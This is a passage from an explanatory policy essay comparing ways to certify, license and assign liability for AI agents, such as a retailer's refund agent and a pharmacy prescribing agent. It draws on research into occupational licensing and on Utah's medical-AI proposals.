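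Autonomy is separate from competence, so the retailer would still need evidence about errors, which Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile is meant to record. Their three levels of assurance resemble those for drones. Each higher level has stronger evidence for the same form of claim.

Medical AI may get something closer to a professional licence. Under one model in the State of Utah's slides, the FDA would evaluate an agent's training, and the state would then monitor the agent through a "digital residency", a name that recalls a trainee doctor's supervised years. This is one of four long-term ideas in the slides and isn't yet a worked-out scheme. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, also argues for common licensing standards. According to The Insider, legislators in Iowa and Idaho are preparing bills to license medical AI, and many such efforts draw on a template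 from the Cicero Institute, a nonprofit founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale.

| Proposal | Who issues it | What they examine | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | A government agency, nonprofit or company independent of the developer | Whether the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy | A change to the agent's design, tools or environment, until renewal |
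| Asserted Profile | The deploying institution | Its own existing evidence | Expiry, a material change, or the agent leaving its stated limits |
| Validated Profile | The deploying institution | The deployment, tested in its own environment | The same |
| Verified Profile | A qualified independent assessor | The same tests, run by the assessor | The same |
| Medical AI licence, as sketched in Utah | The state, with the FDA evaluating training | Training, then supervised practice | Enforcement by the state's licensing division |

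Only the last would be permission in the legal sense. A bank could refuse to deal with a vendor that had no Verified Profile, but the vendor could still legally operate without one. Invalidating a certificate also protects people only if other systems stop accepting it.

### Licensing, liability and voluntary standards

Research on licensed occupations gives reasons for caution. A 2015 White House review, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 studies, but with significantly higher prices in nine of 11. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that customers on a home-repair platform paid much more attention to reviews and prices than to licences, and that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices but no greater satisfaction.

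The evidence from medicine is more favourable to licensing. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied early twentieth-century American midwifery laws and estimated that licensing cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. A mother could not easily judge a midwife's hygiene in advance, and a bad review afterwards would not have protected her. Together, these studies suggest that a licence is most useful where customers can't judge quality and a mistake can kill. They provide little evidence on how best to test software, which a regulator can examine on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it.

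Licensing boards can also protect their members from competition. Dentists dominated North Carolina's dental board when it told non-dentists who whitened teeth at lower prices to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law merely because the state had created it. A medical board that judges AI prescribing has a similar conflict of interest, even when its safety concerns are sound. Utah's AI office has the opposite conflict, because the law requires it to foster innovation as well as protect the public. The office plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals, which should help if neither the vendors nor their competitors choose the evaluators.

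Cost can keep small companies out. Suppose an independent assessment costs £20,000 a year. That comes to about 27p per refund for the small shop and less than 3p for the national chain. If the vendor bought one assessment for all 100 shops that use its agent, each shop would pay £200. But the assessor would then miss the shops where someone had connected the returns database badly. It would be better for the assessor to test the vendor's product and for each shop to run its own drill.

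Liability avoids most of these costs, because a company can start without permission and pays only if it causes harm. It works well when a customer can see and prove the harm, as with a refund, but less well when the victim doesn't know that an agent was involved, the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, or the company can't pay. A company may also try to limit its liability by contract, as Doctronic did with its $200 cap.

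A permit can establish in advance who is liable for an accident. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability for AI agents, uses Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as its case study. Under that Act, a company that gets a car authorised as self-driving takes responsibility for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. An agent's permit could similarly name the company that must pay, and require insurance before the agent starts.

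Voluntary standards are the quickest to change, which matters when vendors replace models every few months. A large bank can enforce one by refusing to buy from vendors that ignore it, but patients and pedestrians have no such power, and the least careful companies are the least likely to volunteer. Official rules can also change quickly. Utah tightened its test and removed two drugs within a year, partly because it had published the agreement and the list of medicines, which let outsiders object to particular terms.

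The chain therefore needs no licence for its refund agent, because a vendor's independent test, local drills and liability for losses should be enough. An official permit is justified for its pharmacy agent. The regulator should limit the permit to a particular version of the agent and list of medicines, and should be able to send either back to full review without closing the whole service.
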